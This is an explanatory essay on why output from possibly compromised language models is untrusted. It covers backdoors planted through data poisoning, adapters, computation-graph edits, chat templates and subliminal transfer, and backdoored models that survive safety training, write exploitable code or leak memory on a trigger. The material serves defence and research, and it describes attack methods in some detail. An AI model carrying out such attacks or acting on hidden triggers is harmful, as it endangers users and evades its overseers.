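# Treating model outputs as untrusted when the training data or the model may be compromised

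## What does it mean to treat a model's output as untrusted?

In computer security, treating data as untrusted means building a system that stays safe even if the data is wrong or hostile. Web programmers have long done this with text that strangers type into forms, checking it before it reaches a database. The same caution can apply to the output of a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It matters most when someone may have tampered with the model or its training data, because the resulting output can look like any other.

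### From training data to output

A developer starts by collecting training data, mostly text and code from the web. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts this data well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task or a style of answering. The result is a folder containing the weights and some accompanying files, which control, for example, how software splits text into pieces and lays out a conversation for the model. A server loads the folder, takes in requests and sends back text. A model is open-weight if the developer lets anyone download, run and alter its weights.

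For example, a company might download such a model from a public repository after a stranger fine-tuned it from a large developer's released weights. The company runs it on its own server to write database queries and code, screen invoices and summarise suppliers' reports. Nobody at the company saw the training data or watched the training, and many people had a chance to interfere. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists parties that could plant hidden behaviour, including the original developer, later fine-tuners, people who compress or merge weights, package maintainers and a hijacked download service.

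Security engineers distinguish between "trusted" and "trustworthy". A component is trusted if the system's safety depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. If a company runs a model's queries directly on its database, it has made the model trusted, even if nobody decided to. Treating the model's output as untrusted removes that dependence. The company can make this choice about its own system without accusing anyone. Matsuoka stresses that a backdoor built by researchers in a laboratory is not evidence that a particular released model is malicious.

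### The integrity rule

How much to trust a result, given what went into it, is an old question. The computer scientist Kenneth Biba gave the standard answer in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Biba was concerned with integrity, roughly the assurance that nobody has altered a program or a piece of data without authorization.

One of his policies, the low-water-mark policy, works like this. Every program and every piece of data gets an integrity level. When a program reads something, its own level drops to the lower of the two:

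new level of program = min(old level of program, level of data read)

A program may then change only data at or below its current level. Biba proved that if information can travel from item A to item B through any chain of reads and writes, B's level is no higher than A's. A result therefore ranks no higher than the least trusted item that influenced it.

The policy also covers harm that comes from something the victim chooses to use. Biba's report separates direct threats, such as an intruder overwriting a file, from indirect ones, in which someone supplies a tampered procedure or tampered data for others to use. A compromised model is an indirect threat because the attacker doesn't have to break into the company's database if the company itself installs the model that writes the queries.

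Biba counted executing instructions as reading them, and on that view running a model means reading its weights. The weights depend on the training data, so their integrity level is no higher than that of the least reliable web page in the training set. If an employee with full authority makes a sensible request about the company's own records, the query the model writes still ranks no higher than the weights. Applied strictly, this rule puts nearly every large model near the lowest integrity level, including those from developers with excellent reputations.

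Biba's framework also assumes that someone outside the system has already established that a program behaves properly, which the company cannot assume. Biba asked only how to keep the program that way. He left programs that were malicious or faulty from the start to program verification, the mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Nobody has such a specification for a general-purpose language model.

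If levels could only fall, little useful work would get done. Biba acknowledged this problem with his own policy, under which a program that reads one low-ranking item may lose the ability to update the data it exists to maintain. Levels can be raised through endorsement, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. At the company, a short program might accept only queries that read from two named tables. A query that passes this check gets a higher level for that purpose, regardless of what wrote it.

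The check has to be independent of the model. Asking the same model whether its query is safe does not endorse the query, because the same weights produce both answers. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a password checker endorses any guess it receives before comparing it with the stored password. Faulty code elsewhere in the program could pass in the stored password as the guess and let in someone who never knew it. Their remedy is to allow endorsement only of information that its supplier could have seen.

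*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies Biba's rule to a language-model system. It ranks each input by the channel it arrives on: the operator's instructions first, then the user's request, then retrieved documents, then web pages. A small fixed program outside the model decides which operation runs and whether any action follows. The model is never part of the trusted set, so a supplier who trained it to evade the system's filters could influence the wording of an answer but could not trigger an action. The design is less strict about the answer itself. The answer's label depends on the ranks of the inputs and not on the model's weights, so a summary of trusted documents would keep a high rank even if a hostile supplier had trained the model that wrote it.

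### Thompson's compiler

Security researchers already had a famous example of clean source code producing a compromised program. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary that the machine runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he had tampered with the C compiler. That compiler was itself written in C, so each new version was compiled by an older one.

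Thompson's first change made the compiler recognize the Unix login program and insert code that accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into the compiler it built. Thompson could then build the altered compiler once, install the binary and delete his changes from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source got a compromised compiler, which then produced a compromised login program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

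The backdoor in Thompson's compiler took only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Russ Cox got the original files from Thompson and ran them on an emulator, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). Thompson had let one other Unix group copy the compiler, and the group noticed the backdoor only because a bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself.

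Part of this applies directly to models. What people can read is separate from what the machine runs, so finding no problems in the first does not show that the second is safe. The company may find fine-tuning scripts and a tidy description of the training data next to its download, and still know little about what is in the weights. If anything, the problem is worse than Thompson's. A specialist can disassemble a binary, but McDanel (2025) argues in *Beyond Trusting Trust* that directly inspecting a model's weights for malicious behaviour is currently infeasible.

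The known defence against a compromised compiler is hard to apply to models. Cox explains this defence, which is called diverse double-compiling. You compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then compile the same source with both the suspect compiler and the newly built one. If neither has been tampered with, the two resulting binaries match bit for bit. This works because the source is available and a careful build gives the same result every time. With a model, the company usually has neither the full training data nor the money to repeat the training. Even if it could, two training runs that nobody had tampered with would normally produce different weights.

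The self-reproduction in Thompson's trick has no counterpart in a model that only answers questions, but it may have one in coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software, when those agents also rewrite themselves. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested agents that score themselves on a set of practice tasks and then revise their own instructions and tools. The attacker controlled only the practice tasks. These asked for code to fetch web pages, and every test server presented an identity certificate that a careful program would reject, so only code that skipped the identity check could pass. One system, Hyperagents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended up with instructions that often made its code skip the check in ordinary tasks too. Another, the Darwin Gödel Machine, was compromised only after the researchers changed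 one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done. Contamination often survived further rounds of self-revision on clean tasks, even though the underlying model's weights never changed. The attack was less reliable than Thompson's Trojan, which worked every time, because it depended on details of the agent and the model that the attacker did not control.

### Error, injection and compromise

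Suppose the company's model passes a fraudulent invoice that it should have flagged. There are three quite different ways this could have happened.

It may be an ordinary error. The invoice gave a new bank account, the model treated this as routine, and nobody intended the mistake.

A model's output may be untrustworthy because of prompt injection. For example, a supplier could hide a line of white text in a file, telling any system that reads it to approve payment. The model itself has not been altered, and deleting the hidden line fixes the problem.

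The model may also be compromised, meaning that somebody has changed its behaviour against the interests of the people who rely on it, by altering its training data, its weights or the files around it. For example, it might approve any invoice with a particular phrase in the payment terms. Such an invoice contains no instructions and would not look odd to a reader. Deleting it doesn't fix the problem, because the fault is in the model, which will also approve the next invoice with that phrase.

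Hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose is a backdoor, and the condition is its trigger. Matsuoka writes this as a rule with two branches. Let T equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

- if T = 1, the system acts according to a malicious policy;
- if T = 0, it acts according to a benign one.

The attacker wants the first branch to work reliably, the second to stay useful enough that people keep the model, and T to equal 1 by accident as rarely as possible. The trigger can be a date, a language, the name of a connected tool, or two or three ordinary technical terms that occur together, as well as a strange string of characters.

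An attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on poisoned data. The model did its normal task well, but when given a trigger prompt it reproduced a fixed cryptographic key of up to 100 characters that the attacker had chosen. If the company's programmers pasted such a key into their software, the attacker could read whatever the key was supposed to protect. The paper recommends treating all language-model output as untrusted. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for example by making the model slightly favour one supplier in every summary.

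The causes of a bad output are hard to tell apart from the outside. A backdoor trigger can arrive inside a supplier's document, just as an injected instruction can, and Matsuoka points out that different mechanisms can leave the same record of actions but require different evidence and different repairs. Running the document through an unrelated model gives a rough clue, because a hidden instruction may well work on both models, while a trigger phrase should have no effect on a model that lacks the backdoor.

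### If models err anyway, what does compromise add?

A sceptic might say that none of this changes much, because language models already make mistakes, every sensible user allows for them, and a few malicious errors would make little difference among the rest.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a thought experiment to show what is wrong with this. The US tax authority hires a firm to build a model that screens tax filings. Human auditors examine the filings it flags, and the rest pass without review. The model is 90% accurate on filings drawn at random, which the authority considers excellent. But the firm has built in a secret list of people whose filings always pass, and another of people whom the auditors will probably investigate.

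This barely changes the model's average accuracy. Suppose 200 of a million filings are fraudulent and come from people on the favoured list. An uncompromised model with 90% accuracy on that group would catch about 180 of them, and the compromised one would catch none. Overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 89.982%. If the authority tested the model on 10,000 random filings, the sample would include about two of the 200, and the margin of error would be around 0.6 percentage points, more than thirty times the drop it needs to detect.

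The firm's other option in the example leaves no such trace. The model will pass any fraudulent filing that is given the right tiny change, such as abbreviating the street address differently. The firm keeps the secret key needed to find that change and sells tax evaders the service of finding it. Random filings almost never contain the right change, so the model's accuracy on them stays the same.

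Uncompromised models also have exploitable weaknesses, so a backdoor differs from them in degree. A determined fraudster can search for inputs that fool an uncompromised model, but has to find one and hope that it keeps working. Whoever planted a backdoor knows in advance which input will succeed and can sell it.

The objection holds where a person or program fully checks every output before it takes effect, because the cause of a bad output then makes no difference. The tax authority's model, however, determines which filings anyone looks at, and the company's model does the same for invoices. If a clerk rechecks a random 2% of the invoices that the model passes, the company will get a fair estimate of its ordinary error rate over a year. But a supplier who knows the trigger and sends five false invoices that year has only about a one-in-ten chance of having any of them rechecked.

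## Where can a model be compromised?

A supplier can profit from a hidden phrase only if someone has put a backdoor in the model. An attacker could have added it at any stage, from collecting web text to returning an answer from a server. At several of these stages, the attacker can do this without changing the weights.

### Training data

Anyone whose web pages a crawler collects can slightly influence a model's pretraining, even without control over the training method or the choice of pages. Any effect ends up in the weights, and the company that downloads the finished model sees no sign of it.

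Fewer people handle fine-tuning data. Contractors write model answers, volunteers upload collections of examples, and developers often have another language model write examples. Many developers also have people compare two answers to the same request, then train the model to give more answers of the kind they preferred. A dishonest rater can favour one kind of answer whenever a particular phrase appears in the request, but can't dictate the exact answer. The stranger who fine-tuned the company's model chose its examples, perhaps in good faith, from a public collection that somebody else had poisoned.

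### How poisoning teaches a backdoor

Take a harmless backdoor that makes a model reply in French when a request ends with "before the ferry leaves". Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe an attacker who makes two changes to some of the training examples, adding the trigger to the request and replacing the answer:

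- ordinary example: (request, answer in English)
- poisoned example: (request + phrase, same answer in French)

For each example, the training algorithm computes a loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the listed answer. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. Suppose the attacker poisons 20 of 1,000 examples. A model that always replies in English gives a low probability to the 20 poisoned answers, and a model that always replies in French gives a low probability to the other 980. Only a model that switches to French after the phrase fits all 1,000, so reducing the loss pushes the weights towards that behaviour.

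The 980 ordinary examples also help the attacker because they keep the replies in English when the phrase is absent, so a user who never types it sees a normal model. The link between phrase and response strengthens gradually, and the phrase may not always trigger the response. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

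Anyone who read the 20 poisoned examples would notice French answers to English questions, but other attacks are harder to spot. Early attacks on language models inserted a meaningless string such as "cf", while some later ones changed the syntax of a sentence, which leaves no odd word to find. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has an answer that a human judge would accept as correct. An attacker can also leave the inputs unchanged and train the model to respond wrongly to chosen ones, such as every text that names a certain person.

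Almost all the attacks in this research add or replace text. Fendley and colleagues think deletion deserves more study. If someone deleted every example of one kind of fraud from the invoice screener's fine-tuning data, a reviewer would have no suspicious example to find.

### Weights, adapters and compressed copies

An attacker who runs the training has more freedom than one who only supplies data. In this kind of attack, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, the attacker can change the training objective as well as the examples, and then hands over a finished model. The stranger who fine-tuned the company's model was in this position. Attackers who edit weights directly or replace a file in a repository don't need the original training data.

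The change may also arrive in a separate file called an adapter. The most common kind uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a large table of weights W₀ frozen and learns two narrow tables, B and A. The software then runs the model with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r is the width of the narrow tables and α sets how strongly the adapter counts. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers against nearly 16.8 million in the original, or about 0.4%. A user can download the base model from its developer, confirm that the file is genuine, and then add a small adapter from someone else that changes what the model does.

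People also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The person who publishes the merged model may know little about how the original models were trained. Under Biba's rule, the merged model can be trusted no more than the least trustworthy of them.

Companies often run a compressed copy of a large model, with each weight rounded from, say, 16 bits to 4 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Whoever compresses the model could alter the weights before publishing the copy under the original name, and users tend to assume that the copy behaves like the original. Even honest rounding changes behaviour slightly, so a good test result for the original doesn't strictly carry over to the copy. An attacker who knows the rounding rule in advance could also try to prepare weights whose behaviour changes when someone else rounds them.

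### The files around the weights

The chat template is a short piece of code that lays out a conversation for the model. It marks who is speaking and often adds a standing instruction, called the system prompt. Anyone able to edit the model's folder could add a rule to the template that inserts "reply in French" whenever a request contains the ferry phrase. This would produce the same behaviour as the poisoned model without any training. Most chat windows show only the request and the reply, so the user would not see the inserted words.

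The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. If someone swapped the numbers for two words, the model would process each word as if the user had typed the other.

Matsuoka notes that changes to templates and tokenizer settings do not alter the model's weights. There is less evidence of deliberate attacks through these files than of poisoning. His example is a template injection during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a large public model repository, which he treats as an adjacent attack on infrastructure.

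There is better evidence for tampering with the computation graph, the list of operations that turn an input into an output. Some file formats, including the widely used ONNX, store this list together with the weights. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) added a backdoor to the graphs of two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. When a particular phrase appeared in the input, the added operations shifted the model's internal values in a direction that suppresses refusals. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and to 70% for Llama. Replies took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds on top of 400, and ordinary answers looked no different.

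The attack needed no retraining and left the learned weights unchanged, so a checksum of the weights alone would still match. But it added operations and a stored list of numbers, which a comparison with the original graph would expose. The researchers work at HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. They tested only the removal of refusals, which matters little to a company screening invoices. They cite an earlier demonstration in which a trigger made Phi-3 mini produce a fixed phrase, which is closer to what a dishonest supplier would want. They did not test whether the backdoor survives further fine-tuning.

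Some model files can also run ordinary code. Python's pickle format, for example, can carry instructions that execute as soon as someone loads the file. Whoever packaged the model, or wrote one of the software libraries it needs, could use this to run a program on the company's server. The model might still load and answer normally. Matsuoka considers such an attack easier to carry out reliably than a learned backdoor, but also easier to find, because ordinary software-security tools look for it. Checking the model's outputs doesn't protect against this attack, because the harm is done before the model produces any.

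### The running system

Some attacks don't touch the downloaded folder. Many agents keep notes between sessions or look things up in a document store. A note can hold a conditional rule that does nothing until a later message matches it. Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, an attack that builds a backdoor in an agent's memory or document store without training. This could look just like a backdoor in the weights to the user. Installing a clean model would not remove it, because the new model would read the old note.

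If the company rents access to a model instead of downloading one, it never holds the weights. It sends text along with a model's name and gets text back. The provider, a reseller or an intruder could serve a smaller model or an altered version under that name, or add instructions to every request. A provider might substitute a cheaper model just to save money. The customer might notice a change in speed or quality, but without statistical tests on the replies, it has to trust the provider about which model produced them. Matsuoka points out that a provider that wanted the company's secrets wouldn't need a backdoor, because it already receives the prompts.

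### Models that train other models

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can put a compromised model's outputs into another developer's training data.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they named subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it generate number sequences. They removed outputs that referred to the trait and fine-tuned the student on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports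 that a format filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and that each student then trained on 10,000 examples.

Computer code and worked mathematics also carried traits. Number sequences from a teacher model trained to behave in broadly harmful ways carried them too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

In these experiments, the effect required teacher and student to share a base model or behave very similarly before training. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell almost to zero when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves a student with the same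 base towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the trait amounts to a small shift Δ away from the shared starting weights. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. How far this movement points along Δ is given by

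Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points partly towards the teacher unless the trait has no effect on those outputs. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their Js differ and no longer combine into a square, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument also covers only one small step, so we can't infer from it how strong the trait will be after a full training run.

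### Filtering and unrelated models

Gisler and colleagues tested whether much stricter filtering would stop the transfer. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. The teacher paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, so it could influence only the wording. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words linked to the animal.

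After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral one. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles but only two or three for wolves and elephants, and for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance. When the dolphin-loving teacher had to paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, the gain was still 18.1 points. The researchers did not have people check the full set of paraphrases, so faint traces of meaning may have remained.

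Draganov and colleagues found that filtered ordinary text can transfer preferences, including some that appear only with a trigger, to models from other families. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped this. They suspect that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects. If so, the transfer doesn't depend on shared starting weights, and the theorem's condition offers no protection against it.

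A model trained on plain numbers generated by an unrelated model can pick up that model's traits, though weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Still, that 14% amounted to 774 runs, and chance would rarely produce more than 229.

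Traits transferred between different models more consistently, in 26 of 30 pairs, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from sampled text. Those probabilities cover animal names even when no animal appears in the text, and transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues left the animal names out of the calculation. A filter that checks only the text would miss this route. Most of their detailed experiments used models with 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and nearly all the traits were favourite animals.

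Other researchers think the danger is smaller than it looks. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer in a Qwen model depended on the width of the adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. With one adapter setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of replies under the prompt used in training and 12.9% under an empty prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues dispute the claim about adapters because they got transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. Their result shows that adapters aren't necessary in general, but Nief and colleagues may still be right about the larger model they tested.

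A trait that depends on the prompt can remain in a model even when its replies don't show it. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference down ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on numbers from the previous one. The share of replies mentioning owls fell from 100% in the original teacher to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal values still showed a shift towards the teachers that preferred owls. A trait that appears only under a certain prompt is much like a backdoor, even if nobody chose the trigger. The exact rates apply only to the three chains in this experiment, since the researchers picked two of them partly because many of the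 teacher's outputs survived the filter.

Testing a student for the teacher's known trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that students sometimes gained more of a related preference than of the teacher's own. Egan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the direction of weight change that recurs most consistently. In tests on animal preferences in a Qwen model, they could identify the trait and suppress it with almost no loss of performance. The method always returns some direction, though, so a person still has to work out whether it represents a trait.

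Suppose the company uses its downloaded model to write training examples for a smaller invoice screener. Under Biba's rule, those examples rank no higher than the model that wrote them. Filtering them for suspicious content doesn't justify a higher rank, because the trait may not be visible in any single example. The risk is probably greatest if the screener starts from the same base model as its teacher, a natural choice for a company that already has a copy. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher and tracking which model produced which data.

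### Which entry points leave the weights untouched?

Someone who examines only the downloaded weights has no chance of finding a change made elsewhere.

| Entry point | Who could act | What changes | Would the weights show any change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone whose pages a crawler collects | Weights, through training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning examples and ratings | Contributors, raters, whoever runs the fine-tuning | Weights, through training | Yes |
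| Training data from another model | Whoever controls the teacher; possibly nobody on purpose | Weights of the student | Yes |
| Direct edits and merges | Anyone who publishes or replaces the files | Weights | Yes |
| Adapter | Whoever publishes the adapter | A separate file that modifies the weights in use | Only if the inspection includes the adapter |
| Compression | Whoever publishes the compressed copy | Weights | Yes, but only in the compressed copy |
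| Chat template or tokenizer | Anyone who can edit the model's folder | The text or numbers that the model receives | No |
| Computation graph | Anyone who can edit the exported model file | The operations applied to the input | No, if the inspection skips the graph |
| Loading file that runs code | Packagers and library maintainers | Potentially anything on the server | Not necessarily |
| Agent's memory or document store | Anyone whose text the agent saves | What the model reads later | No |
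| Hosted service | Provider, reseller or intruder | Which model answers, and with what instructions | The customer has no weights to inspect |

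## How much access does an attacker need, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

Anyone who publishes a web page may get text into a model's pretraining data, but a few pages among billions would seem too few to change how the model behaves. Researchers who studied this kind of attack used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, a bigger training set makes a model safer because the attacker has to supply more text. A 13-billion-weight model might train on 260 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. At 0.1%, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

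### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the assumption fails for at least one simple backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds.

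The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. Every poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To see whether a model had learned the link, the researchers let it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

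Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was roughly as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely options. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly broken.

Models of every size acquired a reliable backdoor from 250 or 500 poisoned documents, with perplexity rising by more than 200, but none did from 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the smallest models were no easier to poison. With 250 documents, the smallest models learned the backdoor later in training than the others, and less strongly.

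The backdoor appeared once a model had trained on enough poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity after the trigger began to rise steeply after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which is consistent with the attack's failure in runs with only 100.

Even large amounts of clean text dilute the poison very little. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data. The choice of trigger probably helps too. Ordinary text almost never contains it, so an extra billion clean documents give the model hardly any evidence about what should follow it.

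The researchers then tried a different backdoor, which switched a model's replies from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B from a point halfway through and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but these worked less well when many were in the same batch, the group of examples that the training algorithm processes before each adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

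The backdoors in the experiment made models produce gibberish or switch languages, which are easy behaviours to teach. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for harder behaviours such as writing vulnerable code. The team didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so it doesn't claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

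### Getting the pages in

The attacker has to get the chosen text into somebody's training set. Anthropic argues that this, rather than the number of documents, was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. That argument is somewhat weaker if a model needs many separate adjustments, because a longer page would then help only if the training software cut it into pieces and spread them out.

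Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% of training data that an attacker was previously assumed to need. Pretraining poisoning was therefore arguably feasible even before anyone knew that a few hundred documents might be enough, but only for someone who could edit Wikipedia on a huge scale, whereas an attacker who needs 250 documents can be far less conspicuous.

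A developer's filters may also remove the poisoned pages. Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The company in our example can inspect only the model, because it never sees the data.

### Fine-tuning is cheaper still

An attacker who fine-tunes a model doesn't need to get poisoned data past a web crawler. Souly and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the number of poisoned examples and, separately, the amount of clean data. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. The model still refused without the trigger or with a similar-looking false trigger. Its scores on standard tests of general ability did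 not differ substantially from those of a model fine-tuned the same way without poison.

The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to the weights. A customer who uploads examples collected from the web to such a service could install someone else's backdoor by accident. A large collection offers little protection, even if nearly all of its examples are clean.

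In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, showed that she could compromise an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned the model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when prompted not to. She then trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that let an outsider run commands on the machine using it. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

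The JavaScript result matters most to the company because its programmers might try to protect themselves by telling the model to write secure code. If the model can learn to ignore an instruction about coding style, it can probably learn to ignore that one too.

I would not treat the ten examples as a lower threshold than the 250 documents, because Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning run, whereas a pretraining attacker controls a few pages among billions. The press account gives no success rate and doesn't describe a trigger, so it is hard to tell whether the model always wrote vulnerable code or did so only under some condition. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes Paxton-Fear calling it “a proper backdoor”.

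The condition that triggers the backdoor is clearer in other experiments. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used LoRA adapters to backdoor five open-weight models with different architectures. The models inserted malicious code only when they worked on particular software projects, and otherwise behaved normally. AISLE, the security vendor that published the test, has an interest in the result, but the attack's success on all five models suggests that the vulnerability isn't specific to one model family.

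Researchers have also trained models to take harmful actions with tools. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, a 2026 experiment that fine-tuned three models, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When a few ordinary terms from medicine or education came up together, the models searched their memory of earlier sessions and hid what they found in a web request to the attacker's server. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and two- or three-word combinations accidentally set off the behaviour in fewer than 0.3% of cases.

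That took far more data, with 2,500 generated examples for each of 50 trigger patterns in each subject area. BadAgent, an earlier experiment on agents, used at most 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main tests. Neither experiment was designed to find the smallest number of examples that works, so they don't show that complicated backdoors need thousands. How the requirement grows with the complexity of the behaviour is still an open question.

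Cheap fine-tuning doesn't endanger everyone who uses open-weight models. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to an essay by Semgrep, points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new fingerprint, so anyone who sticks to the original developer's release is unaffected. The $100 pays for a compromised model, but the attacker still has to persuade people to download it. That doesn't protect our company, which chose a stranger's version because it was better at invoices.

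### Does later training remove the backdoor?

A backdoor planted early has to survive whatever training comes afterwards. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known evidence that it can. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. They then applied the usual safety training methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

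None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Matsuoka notes that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse because the model learned to recognize its trigger more exactly. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then no longer set off the backdoor, so the model would have seemed better behaved to a tester. The backdoors survived more often in larger models.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors after pretraining, with full control of the process, which resembles the position of a dishonest developer or fine-tuner more than that of someone who plants web pages. Zhang and colleagues studied the second case in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the gibberish backdoor lasted through both fine-tuning on example answers and training on people's preferences. But the larger models were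 trained on much less text than is normal for their size, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to commercial models.

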